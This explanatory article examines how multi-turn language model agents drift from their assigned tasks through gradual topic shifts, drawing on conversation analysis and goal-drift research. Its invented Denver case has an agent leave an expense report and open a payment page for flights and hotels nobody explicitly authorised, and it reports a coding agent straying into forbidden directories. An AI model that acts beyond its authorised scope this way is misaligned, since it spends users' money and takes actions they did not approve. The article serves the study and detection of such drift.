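# Gradual topic shifts and loss of the task in multi-turn language model agents

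## What does it mean for an agent to keep to its task in a long conversation?

A language model agent is a language model that works over many turns and can act through tools. It may search the web, edit files, send email or spend money, and the result of each action helps it choose the next. Users give agents tasks that take minutes or hours, and often keep talking to them while they work. Over a long conversation the topic shifts, usually through small connected steps that nobody announces. Most of the time this is harmless, but it becomes a problem when the agent's actions shift with the topic and it ends up doing something nobody asked for, even though each step looked like a sensible reply to the last.

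Two bodies of research are relevant to this problem. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in detail, have described how people move between topics. Computer scientists have measured how far AI agents stray from their instructions, a failure they call goal drift.

### How an agent works turn by turn

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user types a request, which the software around the model places in a longer text, the prompt, and sends to the model. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds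 the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model replies to the user. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to that reply as one turn, but the example below follows conversation analysts, who count each contribution by either party as a turn.

The prompt is a list of messages, each labeled with its source. General instructions, which researchers usually call the system prompt, come first and often contain the agent's goal. The user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and the output of tools come after them. Codex sends the full history at every step, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The agent's task is therefore a few lines of text near the beginning of a record that keeps growing. If the user wrote "March expense report" in the first message, those words are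 still there two hundred steps later, followed by many pages of receipts and search results.

An agent's instructions can remain in the prompt without influencing what it does. Anthropic's engineers use the term "context rot" for a decline in how accurately a model recalls information from its prompt as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) rises. They attribute this partly to the design of the models, which relate every token to every other, so that *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and partly to training data that contains more short texts than long ones. The decline is gradual, and it is smaller in some models than in others.

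Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When a conversation nears that limit, the software compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version and continuing from there. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. A restriction that the user mentioned once, early on, could easily be lost this way.

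### The expense report

In an invented case, an employee asks an agent at the end of March to prepare the March expense report from a folder of receipts (turn 1). The agent has access to the web and the company's payment card. It sorts the receipts and replies that one looks odd because a Denver hotel charged $410 for one night (turn 2). The employee asks whether that is a normal price there (turn 3). The agent looks up the hotel's rates and answers that $410 is about twice the usual rate (turn 4). The employee asks whether there is anything cheaper nearby (turn 5). The agent names three cheaper hotels and says they all have rooms free in April (turn 6). The employee replies that the second one looks good, and that next month's trip is to Denver again, from the 14th to the 16th (turn 7). The agent finds a flight for those dates, selects a room at the second hotel, tells the employee that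 it is completing both bookings and opens the payment page, with the expense report still half done (turn 8).

Each turn here follows from the one before it. The question in turn 3 is about the charge in turn 2, turn 6 lists the cheaper hotels requested in turn 5, and turn 8 uses the hotel and dates from turn 7. Nobody signals a change of topic by saying "by the way" or "leave the report for now". The shift is clear only when turn 8 is compared with turn 1. The agent is about to spend more money, although the user asked for a document about money already spent.

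The agent may or may not have made a mistake here. The user may have lost interest in the odd charge and now want a room for April. People give a hotel and dates to someone who is going to make a booking, and a good human assistant might well have taken the hint. Alternatively, the user may have been thinking aloud. The user never asked for a booking, never mentioned a flight and never withdrew the request for the report. The agent brought up April itself, in turn 6, and then treated a friendly answer to its own remark as permission to buy. The transcript is consistent with both readings. They differ in what the user meant and had authorised, and a reader cannot determine either from the topic alone.

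OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. System messages outrank messages from the developer who built the application, which outrank the user's. The model's own earlier messages and the output of tools have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it, so neither the agent's remark about April nor anything on a hotel's website can authorise a purchase. The user can change the task, because a later message replaces any earlier one at the same level that it contradicts or makes irrelevant. But OpenAI concedes that a follow-up question can be hard to tell from a change of subject, and instructs its models to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant when that is plausible.

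The 2025 text is stricter about actions in the world. It requires the user and agent to share a "scope of autonomy" that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must stop and ask. The agent must stay inside that scope until the original user or developer explicitly approves a change, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest. The document's list of side effects that need care includes ticket purchases. In a worked example close to the Denver case, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to go ahead and book everything. The agent still reads back the dates, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000, and waits for a yes. By that standard, the agent in turn 8 should stop and ask, even if the user does want the room.

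OpenAI replaced this text in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. Users can now override the rule on side effects, which nobody could before, and the new version adds guidance that the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The company's newer products make such situations more likely. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents with continuing responsibilities, whose users set the goals and define what the agents may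 do on their own. A user of such an agent may have stated the original task weeks earlier.

### Task, goal and topic

Task anchoring is the degree to which an agent's actions stay guided by the task that an authorized person gave it. A strongly anchored agent can chat about hotel prices for ten turns and still produce the report it was assigned. Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal without a valid change to that goal.

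Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal that its original instructions specified. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to modify only certain files may comply at first, then gradually extend its work into forbidden directories. The definition covers only the agent's behaviour, not what happens inside the model. It also has no clause about valid changes of goal. Their experiments did not need one, because none of the messages that put pressure on the agent instructed it to change its goal. Real users do give such instructions, often and casually, so outside the laboratory, judging whether an agent has drifted often depends on whether the change of goal was valid, which is the hardest part to check.

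An agent can drift by doing the wrong thing or by failing to do the right one. Arike and colleagues borrow this distinction from psychology and measure the two kinds of drift separately. In the Denver case, the purchase would be drift through action, and the unfinished report may be drift through inaction. Drift through inaction is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear at any particular point in the record.

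Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent as working through a series of temporary subgoals, each of which serves the overall goal. The agent drifts when one subgoal comes to dominate. Its actions may then be reasonable locally but contribute nothing to the task. In one of their examples, an agent has to answer a question in several steps, the first of which is to identify an actress. Its first search finds her, but it then runs three more searches on the same film instead of going on to the next step. Explaining the hotel charge was likewise a proper subgoal of the expense report until about turn 4.

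A topic shift is a change in what the conversation is about, whether or not the task changes. Speakers can shift topic abruptly, with a signal such as "anyway", or through linked steps that none of them presents as a change. A topic shift is sometimes a sign of goal drift, but each can occur without the other. If the user interrupts the report to ask about the weather in Denver, and the agent answers and goes back to the receipts, the topic has shifted but the goal has not. The agent in the film example drifted because it stayed on its topic too long. A program that detects topic changes will therefore miss some drift and flag some conversations in which the agent is still on task.

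Neighbouring turns in the Denver conversation fit together, but the conversation as a whole does not. Linguists describe this as having local coherence without global coherence. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), illustrates local coherence, the fit between neighbouring sentences, with a sentence about Jane's train journey from Paris to Istanbul, followed by one about a conference she had to attend. The conference explains the journey. If the second sentence were "She likes spinach", that link would be lost, although the textbook notes that a reader may go to some trouble to invent another, such as a spinach shortage in France. Neighbouring sentences can also cohere by staying with the same people and things, or by drawing on the same vocabulary. Global coherence is a property of the whole text, as when a story follows a plot or an essay supports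 a claim.

When applied to conversations rather than texts, local coherence is how well a turn fits the turn before it, and global coherence is how well the whole conversation fits one purpose. The Denver conversation is locally coherent throughout, but its global coherence depends on the purpose it is judged against. It stops being coherent as the preparation of an expense report after turn 4 or 5, but as a conversation about getting a better deal on Denver hotels it is coherent almost from the start. An agent that infers its purpose from the most recent turns will therefore not notice a problem.

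### Noticing a change and resisting it

The case raises two questions: whether an agent notices that small steps have carried it away from its task, and whether it should resist. An agent may notice the change and rightly go along with it because the user has changed plans. Another may never notice and stay with the report only because it cannot pay for a flight. An agent's behaviour therefore does not always show whether it noticed the change. Arike and colleagues found some drift in every agent they tested, while *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer agents keep to their goal well under pressure but often adopt drift that is already present in their context. Few experiments directly compare gradual and abrupt changes.

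Studies of whether a program can spot a change rely on a few standard measures. Many start from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a passage in such a way that passages with similar meanings receive similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

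cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where the top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. Turns 5 and 6 of the Denver conversation, both about cheaper hotels, would probably score high, and turns 1 and 8 a good deal lower. The measure captures likeness of subject matter and has no access to permission. "Book the room" and "don't book the room yet" usually lie close together.

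The remaining terms describe how well a detector performs. Suppose that 20 out of 100 conversations contain real goal drift, and that a detector flags 25, 15 of them correctly. Recall is the share of drifting conversations that the detector catches, 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 15 of 25, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of conversations without drift that it flags by mistake, 10 of 80, or 12.5%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.67 here, and it falls sharply if either one is poor. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible alarm threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen drifting conversation higher than a randomly chosen one without drift, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

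All of these figures depend on someone first labeling each conversation as drifting or sound. The label is easy to choose when a coding agent edits a forbidden directory. But two careful people could label the Denver conversation differently, and the detector's score would change depending on which label was used.

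## How do people move to a new topic without a visible break?

Conversation analysis is the study of how people organise talk as they produce it. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson founded it in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. Its evidence is recorded conversation that no experimenter or interviewer set up, such as the audiotapes and transcripts that Schegloff and Sacks used in *Opening up Closings*. The transcripts time silences to a tenth of a second and show where voices overlap, where a speaker breathes in and which syllables rise in pitch.

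Analysts need this detail because they try to rely on how the listener responded rather than on their own guesses about what the speaker meant. If someone announces news and the listener says "Oh really?", the listener has treated it as something to talk about, and both the speaker and the analyst can see that.

Topics are still hard to study with this method. In *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, Yang (2019) reviews decades of attempts to define "topic" and finds none satisfactory, partly because two people can talk coherently without agreeing on what they are talking about. Schegloff and Sacks point out that each new utterance can revise what the topic has been "all along". Yang therefore leaves the term undefined and studies what people do when they start, change or resume a topic, using 112 telephone conversations from California and England, most of them between relatives,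 friends and neighbours.

### Moving on without closing anything

In lectures that Yang quotes, Sacks argued that the best way to change topic is a "stepwise move", in which the speaker links the new topic to what was just being discussed instead of finishing the old one first. In one of his examples, the mention of a tiny dog led to *Born Free*, a film about orphaned lion cubs. Schegloff and Sacks describe a similar procedure, which they call topic shading. A speaker fits "differently focused but related talk" to the last thing said on a topic and pays no particular attention to ending it, so some topics have no identifiable end.

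People can also close a topic, for example by exchanging "Okay?" and "Alright". Schegloff and Sacks did not regard this as the normal way to leave a topic. Closing a topic this way can suggest that it was the last one, and so let the speakers begin their goodbyes.

Because people prefer connected talk, they often hold back something they want to mention until it fits what somebody else has just said, and the right moment may never come. Schegloff and Sacks cite a meeting that engineering students at Columbia University had arranged with their dean so that they could complain. Nobody complained. When a reporter asked why, one student replied, "The conversation never got around to that." The students presumably knew throughout what the meeting was for.

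### Jefferson's five steps

In 1984, Jefferson examined how people move on from talking about a trouble. It is hard to go straight from a friend's account of an illness to a cheerful story about a party without disrupting the conversation. According to Yang's summary of the paper, Jefferson found a five-step way of doing it. The person with the trouble sums it up, then moves to an ancillary matter, which is connected with the trouble but less central. The listener stabilises that matter as the topic by asking about it or adding to it. The listener then produces a pivotal utterance, a remark that fits the current talk but could also start a new topic. The new topic then develops from that remark.

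One of Jefferson's cases starts from a complaint about not being able to go typing. Jenny moves on to the roads, which were so bad that she had doubted she could make a certain drive. Vera asks whether they were very bad. Jenny says no, you just have to be that little bit more careful, and Vera replies that she thinks it is that little bit warmer tonight. Vera's reply still concerns driving conditions, but it could equally well open a chat about the weather.

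Yang examined three telephone calls to see whether the same steps appear when nobody is trying to get away from talk about a trouble. In one call, Lesley's mother tells her about an awful hail storm that afternoon, with stones like half-crowns, a large old British coin. The mother sums up by saying that it is terrible weather for the time of year (step 1). Lesley agrees and remarks that the flowers are not coming out (step 2). They compare gardens. The mother has a couple of daffodils and some crocuses, while Lesley has snowdrops, a few scillas and crocuses that look battered (step 3). Lesley says that she pruned some roses and gave them manure, and that she has run out but Mark can mix her some more when he comes home tomorrow (step 4). Her mother asks whether he is coming tomorrow night. Lesley says he is coming at five o'clock and starts to work out the journey, since the travellers usually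 get up at about two in the morning. Her mother says that Miriam has to set off at three when she goes, and by the end of the extract they are discussing what an awful time that is to get up (step 5).

The conversation moves from hail to early rising over 62 lines of transcript, and neither woman openly changes the subject. Most of the shift happens through the remark about Mark. The remark belongs to the talk about manure, because Mark will mix the manure, but it also introduces a person, a journey and a time of day. Nothing in it determines which of these will matter. The mother's first response is partly inaudible but contains the word "compound", so she seems to stay briefly with the manure. She takes up the arrival only in her next question. A pivotal utterance is much easier to identify after the topic has changed than before, because many remarks could have become pivots but did not.

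The call fits Jefferson's pattern fairly well, but in the original pattern the person with the trouble makes the first two moves, whereas here the mother sums up the storm and Lesley brings in the flowers. Because a complaint about hail is itself a small trouble, Yang's other two calls are better evidence that the pattern extends beyond talk about troubles. In one, Edna and Olive go from a friend's pension to what it would pay for, then to the cost of hairdressing, Olive's wig, the good time she had while wearing it and the trophy she won. In the other, a man's story about mispronouncing the name of a Kent village at a railway station leads to the county's train service and then to his friend's military service in Canterbury.

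Figurative expressions make especially good pivots. Holt and Drew (2005), whose findings Yang reports, studied phrases such as "had a good innings", a cricketing expression for a long life, and "make a hole in your pocket". Such a phrase both sums up the talk so far and prepares for what comes next, so it combines two of Jefferson's steps. After talk of an expensive car repair, for example, a remark about the hole in someone's pocket would close the discussion of the repair and make it easy to start talking about money. Similar remarks can also end a topic. Schegloff and Sacks give a transcript of a call in which one woman says that things always work out for the best, the other agrees, and they say goodbye within a few words.

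### The links between one step and the next

Jefferson's steps describe how a conversation moves from one topic to another, but they don't explain why each turn sounds like a natural reply to the last. Yang identifies several kinds of link between the turns.

Repeating words is the plainest way to link a turn to an earlier one. Jenny talks about being "that little bit" more careful when driving, and Vera later says it is "that little bit" warmer, which ties her comment on the temperature to Jenny's comment on driving. Pronouns also link turns, because the listener has to look back to interpret them. When Vera asks whether "they" were very bad, she means the roads. Ellipsis, the omission of words that the listener can supply, works in much the same way. When Lesley's mother mentions the daffodils in her garden, Lesley answers "Oh I haven't", which makes sense only with the previous turn in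 mind.

Speakers also link turns by naming things in the same class. Daffodils, crocuses and snowdrops, for example, are all spring flowers. The class can be loose, as with Edna's hair and Olive's wig. Speakers can also move up or down a level, from flowers in general to daffodils, or from a village to the county around it.

The class can be specific to the conversation. Olguín's encyclopedia entry *Topic* (2026) repeats an example from Sacks's lectures in which a person applying to rent an apartment mentions having a fourteen-year-old son. The landlord says that is all right, but says sorry when the applicant adds that there is also a dog. The son and the dog belong to the same class here because both are possible reasons for refusing a tenant. Someone who didn't know the conversation was about a rental would find the connection hard to see.

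The invented Denver conversation has the same kinds of links. The employee asks whether "that" is a normal price "there", asks for "anything cheaper" without repeating "hotel", and likes "the second one". The mention of next month's trip is then a pivotal utterance, because it fits the talk about hotels and can also start a booking. Most of these links connect a turn only to the one just before it, so a chain of them doesn't limit how far a conversation can move from its starting point.

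### Changes that people announce

Other changes of topic are easy to hear. In another of Yang's calls, a friend named Joy has been telling Lesley how grown-up Lesley's son looks. Joy takes a long breath, says "Anyway what I'm phoning for", and starts talking about a programme she has put in an envelope. The programme has no connection with the son, and "anyway" signals to Lesley that a new topic is coming.

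Changes like this tend to occur where the ordinary flow from one remark to the next has stopped or has not yet begun. Olguín and Yang both describe work from the 1980s in which Button and Casey found them after the opening exchange of a call, when a call might be about to close, and after turns that had ended a topic. Maynard (1980) found that people often change topic after a disagreement, or when a listener has stopped responding properly.

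Button and Casey also described how speakers start the new topic, which they can do by asking an open question such as "What's new?", asking about a particular event in the other person's life, or announcing some news of their own. Olguín analyses an announcement in a Spanish telephone call. As a mother is handing the phone to her son, her daughter breaks in to say that Daddy has found Macarena, the daughter's baby, completely changed. The mother says "Oh really?" The daughter merely confirms it, and says more only after her mother asks what Daddy said and whether the baby has got bigger. According to Olguín, a speaker who starts a topic this way makes a proposal, which the other person can accept or decline in the next turn. Stepwise movement provides no obvious point at which to refuse, so Lesley's mother never had to decide whether she wanted to talk about getting up early.

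Riou (2017), in *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation*, measured the signals in six fifteen-minute conversations between friends or relatives. Riou divided the talk into 2,606 units, each of which could have been a complete turn, and judged that 212 of them began a new topic. A second coder, who did not know which signals were under study, repeated this for two of the conversations. The coders' agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.73 substantial, but the two coders still sometimes disagreed about whether the topic had changed.

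Riou then compared 175 of the transitions with 275 units that continued a topic, looking for three cues: a question, an opening word or phrase such as "well", "so" or "you know", and an unusually wide pitch range, in the top quarter of that speaker's own values. The odds that a unit began a new topic were 4.6 times as high with a question, 4.0 times as high with a wide pitch range and 2.5 times as high with an opening word or phrase. Units with two cues had odds about 13.6 times as high as units with none.

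Even so, 17% of the transitions had none of the three cues, while 57% of the units that continued a topic had at least one. In the full set of units, 52 of the 243 questions began a new topic. A listener who treated every question as a change of topic would be right 21% of the time and would catch a quarter of the changes. Riou counted stepwise and disjunctive transitions together, so the 17% does not show how often stepwise transitions have none of the cues.

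Listeners sometimes challenge a speaker's link between topics. In one of Riou's conversations, Jim and another speaker are discussing genetic research when Jim says, with a wide pitch range, "well I hope they use fractals". By saying "they", Jim presents this as a remark about the same scientists. The other speaker asks, "in biology research?", which Riou treats as a challenge to Jim's claim that the subjects are connected. Jim then has to explain what fractals have to do with biology.

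### Connected or disjunctive, marked or unmarked

When people call a change of topic abrupt, they may mean that the new topic is unrelated to the old one or that the speaker signalled the change. Yang separates these two meanings and criticises an earlier classification for considering only how the speaker manages the change. Yang's calls include examples of all four combinations of related or unrelated topics with signalled or unsignalled changes.

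| | Marked: the speaker signals a change | Unmarked: the speaker gives no signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected: the new topic has a link with the old one** | Emma says that her toenails are falling off. Her sister breaks in with "Oh, wait a minute" and describes a friend's toenail operation. | Lesley and her mother go from a hail storm to early rising by way of flowers, manure and Mark. |
| **Disjunctive: the new topic has no link with the old one** | After talk about Lesley's son, Joy says "Anyway" and gives her reason for phoning. | After talk about cushion covers, Lesley's mother asks whether she is teaching this week. |

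Yang follows Sacks in calling changes like the one about toenails "touched-off transitions". Something in the talk reminds a speaker of another matter, and the speaker raises it at once instead of approaching it by steps. Speakers in Yang's calls usually signal the change with "oh", "you know", "it's funny", or exclamations such as "God" or "hey". "By the way" was uncommon. In Yang's example, a man discussing family plans uses it when he suddenly mentions having thought of Lesley while out at lunch, which has no visible link to the previous topic. Yang takes the signals as evidence that people expect talk to be connected, because speakers acknowledge when they are about to depart from what the other person was saying. Touched-off transitions tend to come when the earlier topic is already running out.

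An unmarked disjunctive change can still be noticeable. Before Lesley's mother asked about teaching, she and Lesley had exchanged several short closing turns, such as "Right" and "Yes", and then been silent for 1.2 seconds. Her question contained no signal of a new topic, but the closing turns and the silence had already made clear that the talk about cushion covers was over.

The table suggests why stepwise transitions could be hard to detect. A listener who relied on signal words would miss the changes in the right-hand column. A listener who compared each remark only with the previous one would tend to miss the changes in the top row, where a link is present. Both listeners would miss the changes in the hail-storm and Denver conversations. This is an inference from the definitions, since neither Yang nor Riou tested what listeners detect.

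### How much the recordings can show

Researchers widely regard stepwise transition as the most common way to change topic, but they have studied it little. Yang says this is because examples are hard to find, since they run over long stretches of transcript and have no clear boundary to search for. Most of what is known comes from Jefferson's paper and a few that built on it. Yang uses three extracts to argue that the five steps extend to ordinary topics, but does not count the stepwise transitions that followed a different pattern. Many of the calls involve the same few people, including Lesley and her mother, and Yang acknowledges that their habits could be over-represented. The recordings are audio only, so they don't capture gaze or gesture.

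It is also unclear whether the speakers noticed the change. Lesley and her mother move from hail to early rising without comment, perhaps because neither noticed, or because both noticed and did not mind.

Most of these calls had no task to lose track of. Schegloff and Sacks find that when people begin a conversation with a single topic in mind, such as when a student visits an instructor's office, they regularly bring that topic to a clear close instead of drifting into another. A request to an agent is more like the student's visit than a call between mother and daughter, so family calls may lead us to overestimate how easily conversations about a task drift. However, the students who met their dean also had a purpose and never got around to it. Schegloff later argued that an unanswered request can keep a conversation coherent while its topics change.

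## What keeps people on task while the topic changes?

In *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction* (1990), Schegloff used a single telephone call between two teenagers, Bonnie and Jim, to show how an unanswered request can keep a conversation coherent.

### Borrowing a BB gun

Bonnie asks Jim for a favor, mentions that she phoned the other day, and asks to borrow his gun (lines 9–10 of the transcript). She means a BB gun, an air gun that fires small pellets. Jim agrees at line 90.

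In between, they talk about several other things. Jim pauses for more than a second and then asks "My gun?" and "What gun." He owns more than one and wants to know which she means, but Bonnie takes him to mean that he doesn't have one. Once they sort this out, she asks for a really long one. Jim asks why, and she says she is doing a pantomime in drama class to a record called "Annie Get Your Gun". He asks whether she will be on stage in front of the whole school, whether they do it at lunch, whether she is a good actress and, when she says no, how she came to be Annie. Bonnie is explaining that everybody in the class has to do a different pantomime when Jim interrupts with "Yeah, you can use it."

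Bonnie understands that line, even though on the page it seems to come from nowhere. The last gun anyone mentioned was Annie's, and Bonnie had asked to "borrow" Jim's gun, not to "use" it. After a short pause she asks "Can?" to make sure he didn't say "can't". Schegloff points out that someone who was lost would have said "huh?" or "what?" instead. Bonnie was still waiting for an answer to her request, so she heard the line as that answer.

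Conversation analysts call a request and its answer an adjacency pair. The request makes a certain kind of reply relevant, and the sequence stays open until that reply comes. Speakers can insert other talk before the answer, and Schegloff sorts such talk by what it does for the pair. Asking which gun Bonnie means clarifies the request, and asking why she wants it gives Jim what he needs to decide. Talk can also prepare for a request, as the mention of the favor did, or follow the answer, as when the two arrange how Bonnie will get the gun. On this account, listeners are always asking themselves "why that now", and they can often work out the answer from an open request when the topic doesn't explain it.

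Schegloff notes that some of the talk, about Bonnie's skill as an actress, has no obvious bearing on the loan. Jim came back to the gun anyway. A single call shows that people can return to a request after unrelated talk, but not how often they forget what someone has asked them. Yang adds that topics still matter to speakers, who follow agendas in formal meetings and work to raise, leave and resume subjects in ordinary talk.

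### When topic and task separate

Between lines 10 and 90, the topic changes but the task stays the same. After line 90, Bonnie and Jim are still talking about his guns, but the plan changes from Jim bringing one to Bonnie fetching one. Bonnie first asks Jim to bring the gun to a meeting that evening, and he says "Sure". She wants the longest one. Jim offers his good one, which he says shoots well but admits doesn't look all that good, and suggests that she come over and choose between two. She agrees, although she will have to bring a friend, and her agreement makes the change of plan valid.

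People can also misunderstand each other without noticing while the topic stays the same. When Jim asks Bonnie why she would like a really long gun, she replies, "You don't have a really long one." The topic hasn't changed, but Jim is baffled and says "What?" Bonnie had taken his questions and silences as signs that he was about to refuse, while he thought he was only asking for a reason.

Agents have trouble when a task changes in this way. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models, with simulated users who added to, revised or withdrew part of a request while the agent was working on a website. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions. If the employee in the Denver example had said at turn 3 that the report should cover February instead, the conversation would still have been about expenses, and an agent that tracked only the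 topic could easily have finished the report for the wrong month.

The request for the March report was also an open sequence, but that did not bring the Denver agent back to it. Schegloff's analysis suggests testing whether the pending response depends on each side exchange. The price of the hotel room passes this test because the agent needs it to determine whether the charge is an error, while the cheaper hotels nearby fail. But Jim's questions about acting would also fail, so the test identifies digressions but doesn't show which ones will lead to drift.

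An open sequence also usually ends before the task does. Jim had answered Bonnie's request at line 90, but he still had the gun. An agent that replies "Sure, I'll prepare the report" has likewise answered the user but done none of the work. After that, the agent has to keep track of its promise with less help from the structure of the conversation.

### Leaving a subject and returning to it

Speakers can warn each other about a digression. Schegloff and Sacks call "by the way" a misplacement marker. Speakers use it to signal that the next remark may be out of place and that the listener should not rely on its position to interpret it. A passenger who has been chatting for some time with the person in the next seat might say, "By the way, my name is ...", because introductions normally come first. A speaker can also use it to insert a remark between a question and its answer.

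Bonnie used no such marker when she asked whether Jim's mother had told him about her earlier call, although the question seemed to interrupt her own request for a favor. Schegloff argues that the question was in the right place. Jim had just heard that she wanted a favor, so he could work out that the earlier call had been about the same thing. If Bonnie had said "by the way", she would have been telling him not to look for that connection. Misplacement markers therefore depend on what the speakers are doing as well as what they are talking about, and a change of subject that serves the task may occur without one.

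*Side sequences* (Jefferson, 1972) is about breaks that interrupt an activity without ending it. According to Yang, Jefferson distinguished two ways of returning to the activity. A speaker can continue as though the break had not happened. In one example, a storyteller is talking about a man scared of dancing when the listeners start discussing what happens when a girl asks someone to dance. The storyteller then continues with "So he says 'no'." A speaker can also resume openly, which shows that getting back is a problem. In another conversation, someone stops a side discussion with "Listen" and begins the interrupted point again.

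Yang found that people usually resume a topic by repeating some of their earlier words. Carrie, whose husband has recently died, tells Skip that she had a very nice letter from Philip Hammond. Skip keeps responding to other things she says, such as what a gentleman Hammond was and how far he would have had to travel to the funeral. Carrie answers him and then returns to the letter, each time repeating that Hammond wrote a very nice one. The repetition shows the listener which earlier topic the speaker means. Explicit announcements are rare in Yang's calls, and one of them did not go smoothly. When Emma says she is "getting back to" an ointment and asks whether a woman's nail is all right now, Lottie is silent for 1.5 seconds and then asks, "Her nail?"

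Jim repeated almost none of Bonnie's words when he agreed to lend the gun, and she had to check only one of his words. Comparing the two calls suggests that people need less help returning to an unanswered request than to a topic that has merely lapsed, though neither Schegloff nor Yang tested this.

Some of the signals are very small. *Getting back to prior talk* (Local, 2004) describes "and-uh" and "and-uhm" as back-connecting devices, which link what comes next to something said earlier. But "and uh" does not always signal a return to the main business, because it can also help a speaker stop. *A practice for re-exiting a sequence* (Schegloff) discusses a call in which Marsha finishes a story and Tony responds as if there were more to come. She says "And uh" and waits about a fifth of a second, and Tony starts to speak.

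### How much do people notice?

Most of these examples come from analysts who could replay a recording. Schmidt, Bergey and colleagues, in *Dynamics of topic exploration in conversation* (2025), asked ordinary readers to mark where topics changed in transcripts of 200 video calls. The callers were strangers in the United States who had been told to talk for at least 25 minutes about anything they liked. Each reader saw one conversation laid out like text messages, clicked wherever a new topic began and typed a short label for it. After excluding people who had marked very few or very many changes, the researchers had 1,505 readers, between 3 and 11 per conversation.

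The readers often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of marks two readers share divided by the number of different marks they made between them. If two readers mark 20 changes each and nine match, they have made 31 different marks, and their similarity is 9/31, or 0.29. The average in the study was 0.293, even though marks within five turns of each other counted as a match.

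Schmidt and colleagues regard this as meaningful consensus, but Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance. The conversations averaged 357 turns. If two readers each placed 20 marks at random over that many turns, about nine of one reader's marks would fall within five turns of one of the other's. Chance could therefore account for much of the agreement. *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue* (Soni, Spillane and colleagues, 2021) reported a kappa of 0.64, which corrects for chance, but it came from two annotators and only five telephone conversations.

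The wording of the conversations gives better evidence that the marks meant something. Schmidt and colleagues compared embeddings of the 10 utterances before each point with those of the 10 after it. Cosine similarity was lower where a reader had marked a change than in the stretches just before it. If the marks were unrelated to the wording, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand times. With windows of 15 or 20 utterances, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that longer windows are more likely to contain another change of topic, which would make the difference harder to detect. If a program used the same method to look for drift, its results would also depend on the window length.

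The researchers reject the possibility that conversations simply wander and that readers add a new label whenever the talk has gone too far from the last one. They do so because similarity fell sharply at the marked changes, and because some topics followed others more often than chance would predict. But the sharp fall is an average over all the marks, and the study did not separate abrupt changes from gradual ones. A number of abrupt changes could therefore produce it even if many others were gradual. The average also can't show how many gradual shifts the readers left unmarked.

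These readers were outsiders looking for topic changes in small talk. People taking part in a conversation, with a job to do, may notice much less. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students in separate rooms typed messages to each other for 15 minutes to find the differences between two colorings of the same cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to people discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards, 8 of 19 students failed to identify that this had happened. In a second version, where students chose which of five famous people they would like to spend a day with, 5 of 15 missed it.

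Outside judges did far better with the same conversations. They misclassified one of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first version and four of the 20 from the second. The judges knew what to look for and had as long as they wanted, while the students were busy with a task. The students' answers were also unreliable in the other direction, since six of another 20 students, whose conversations had no crossings, said that there had been some.

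Similarly, in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016), most participants failed to notice when an accomplice inserted a nonsensical line into a face-to-face conversation. According to Yeshiva University, the study had 30 participants, and eight minutes in, the accomplice said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguist's famous example of a grammatical sentence with no meaning.

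The researchers think listeners assume a remark must be relevant and explain away the ones that don't fit. Bonnie relied on much the same habit to make sense of "Yeah, you can use it". The habit lets people follow an abrupt return to the task, but it may also lead them to overlook a remark unrelated to the task. Gradual shifts give listeners less to explain away, so people may miss them more often, but these experiments tested only abrupt breaks.

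### Differences between people and models

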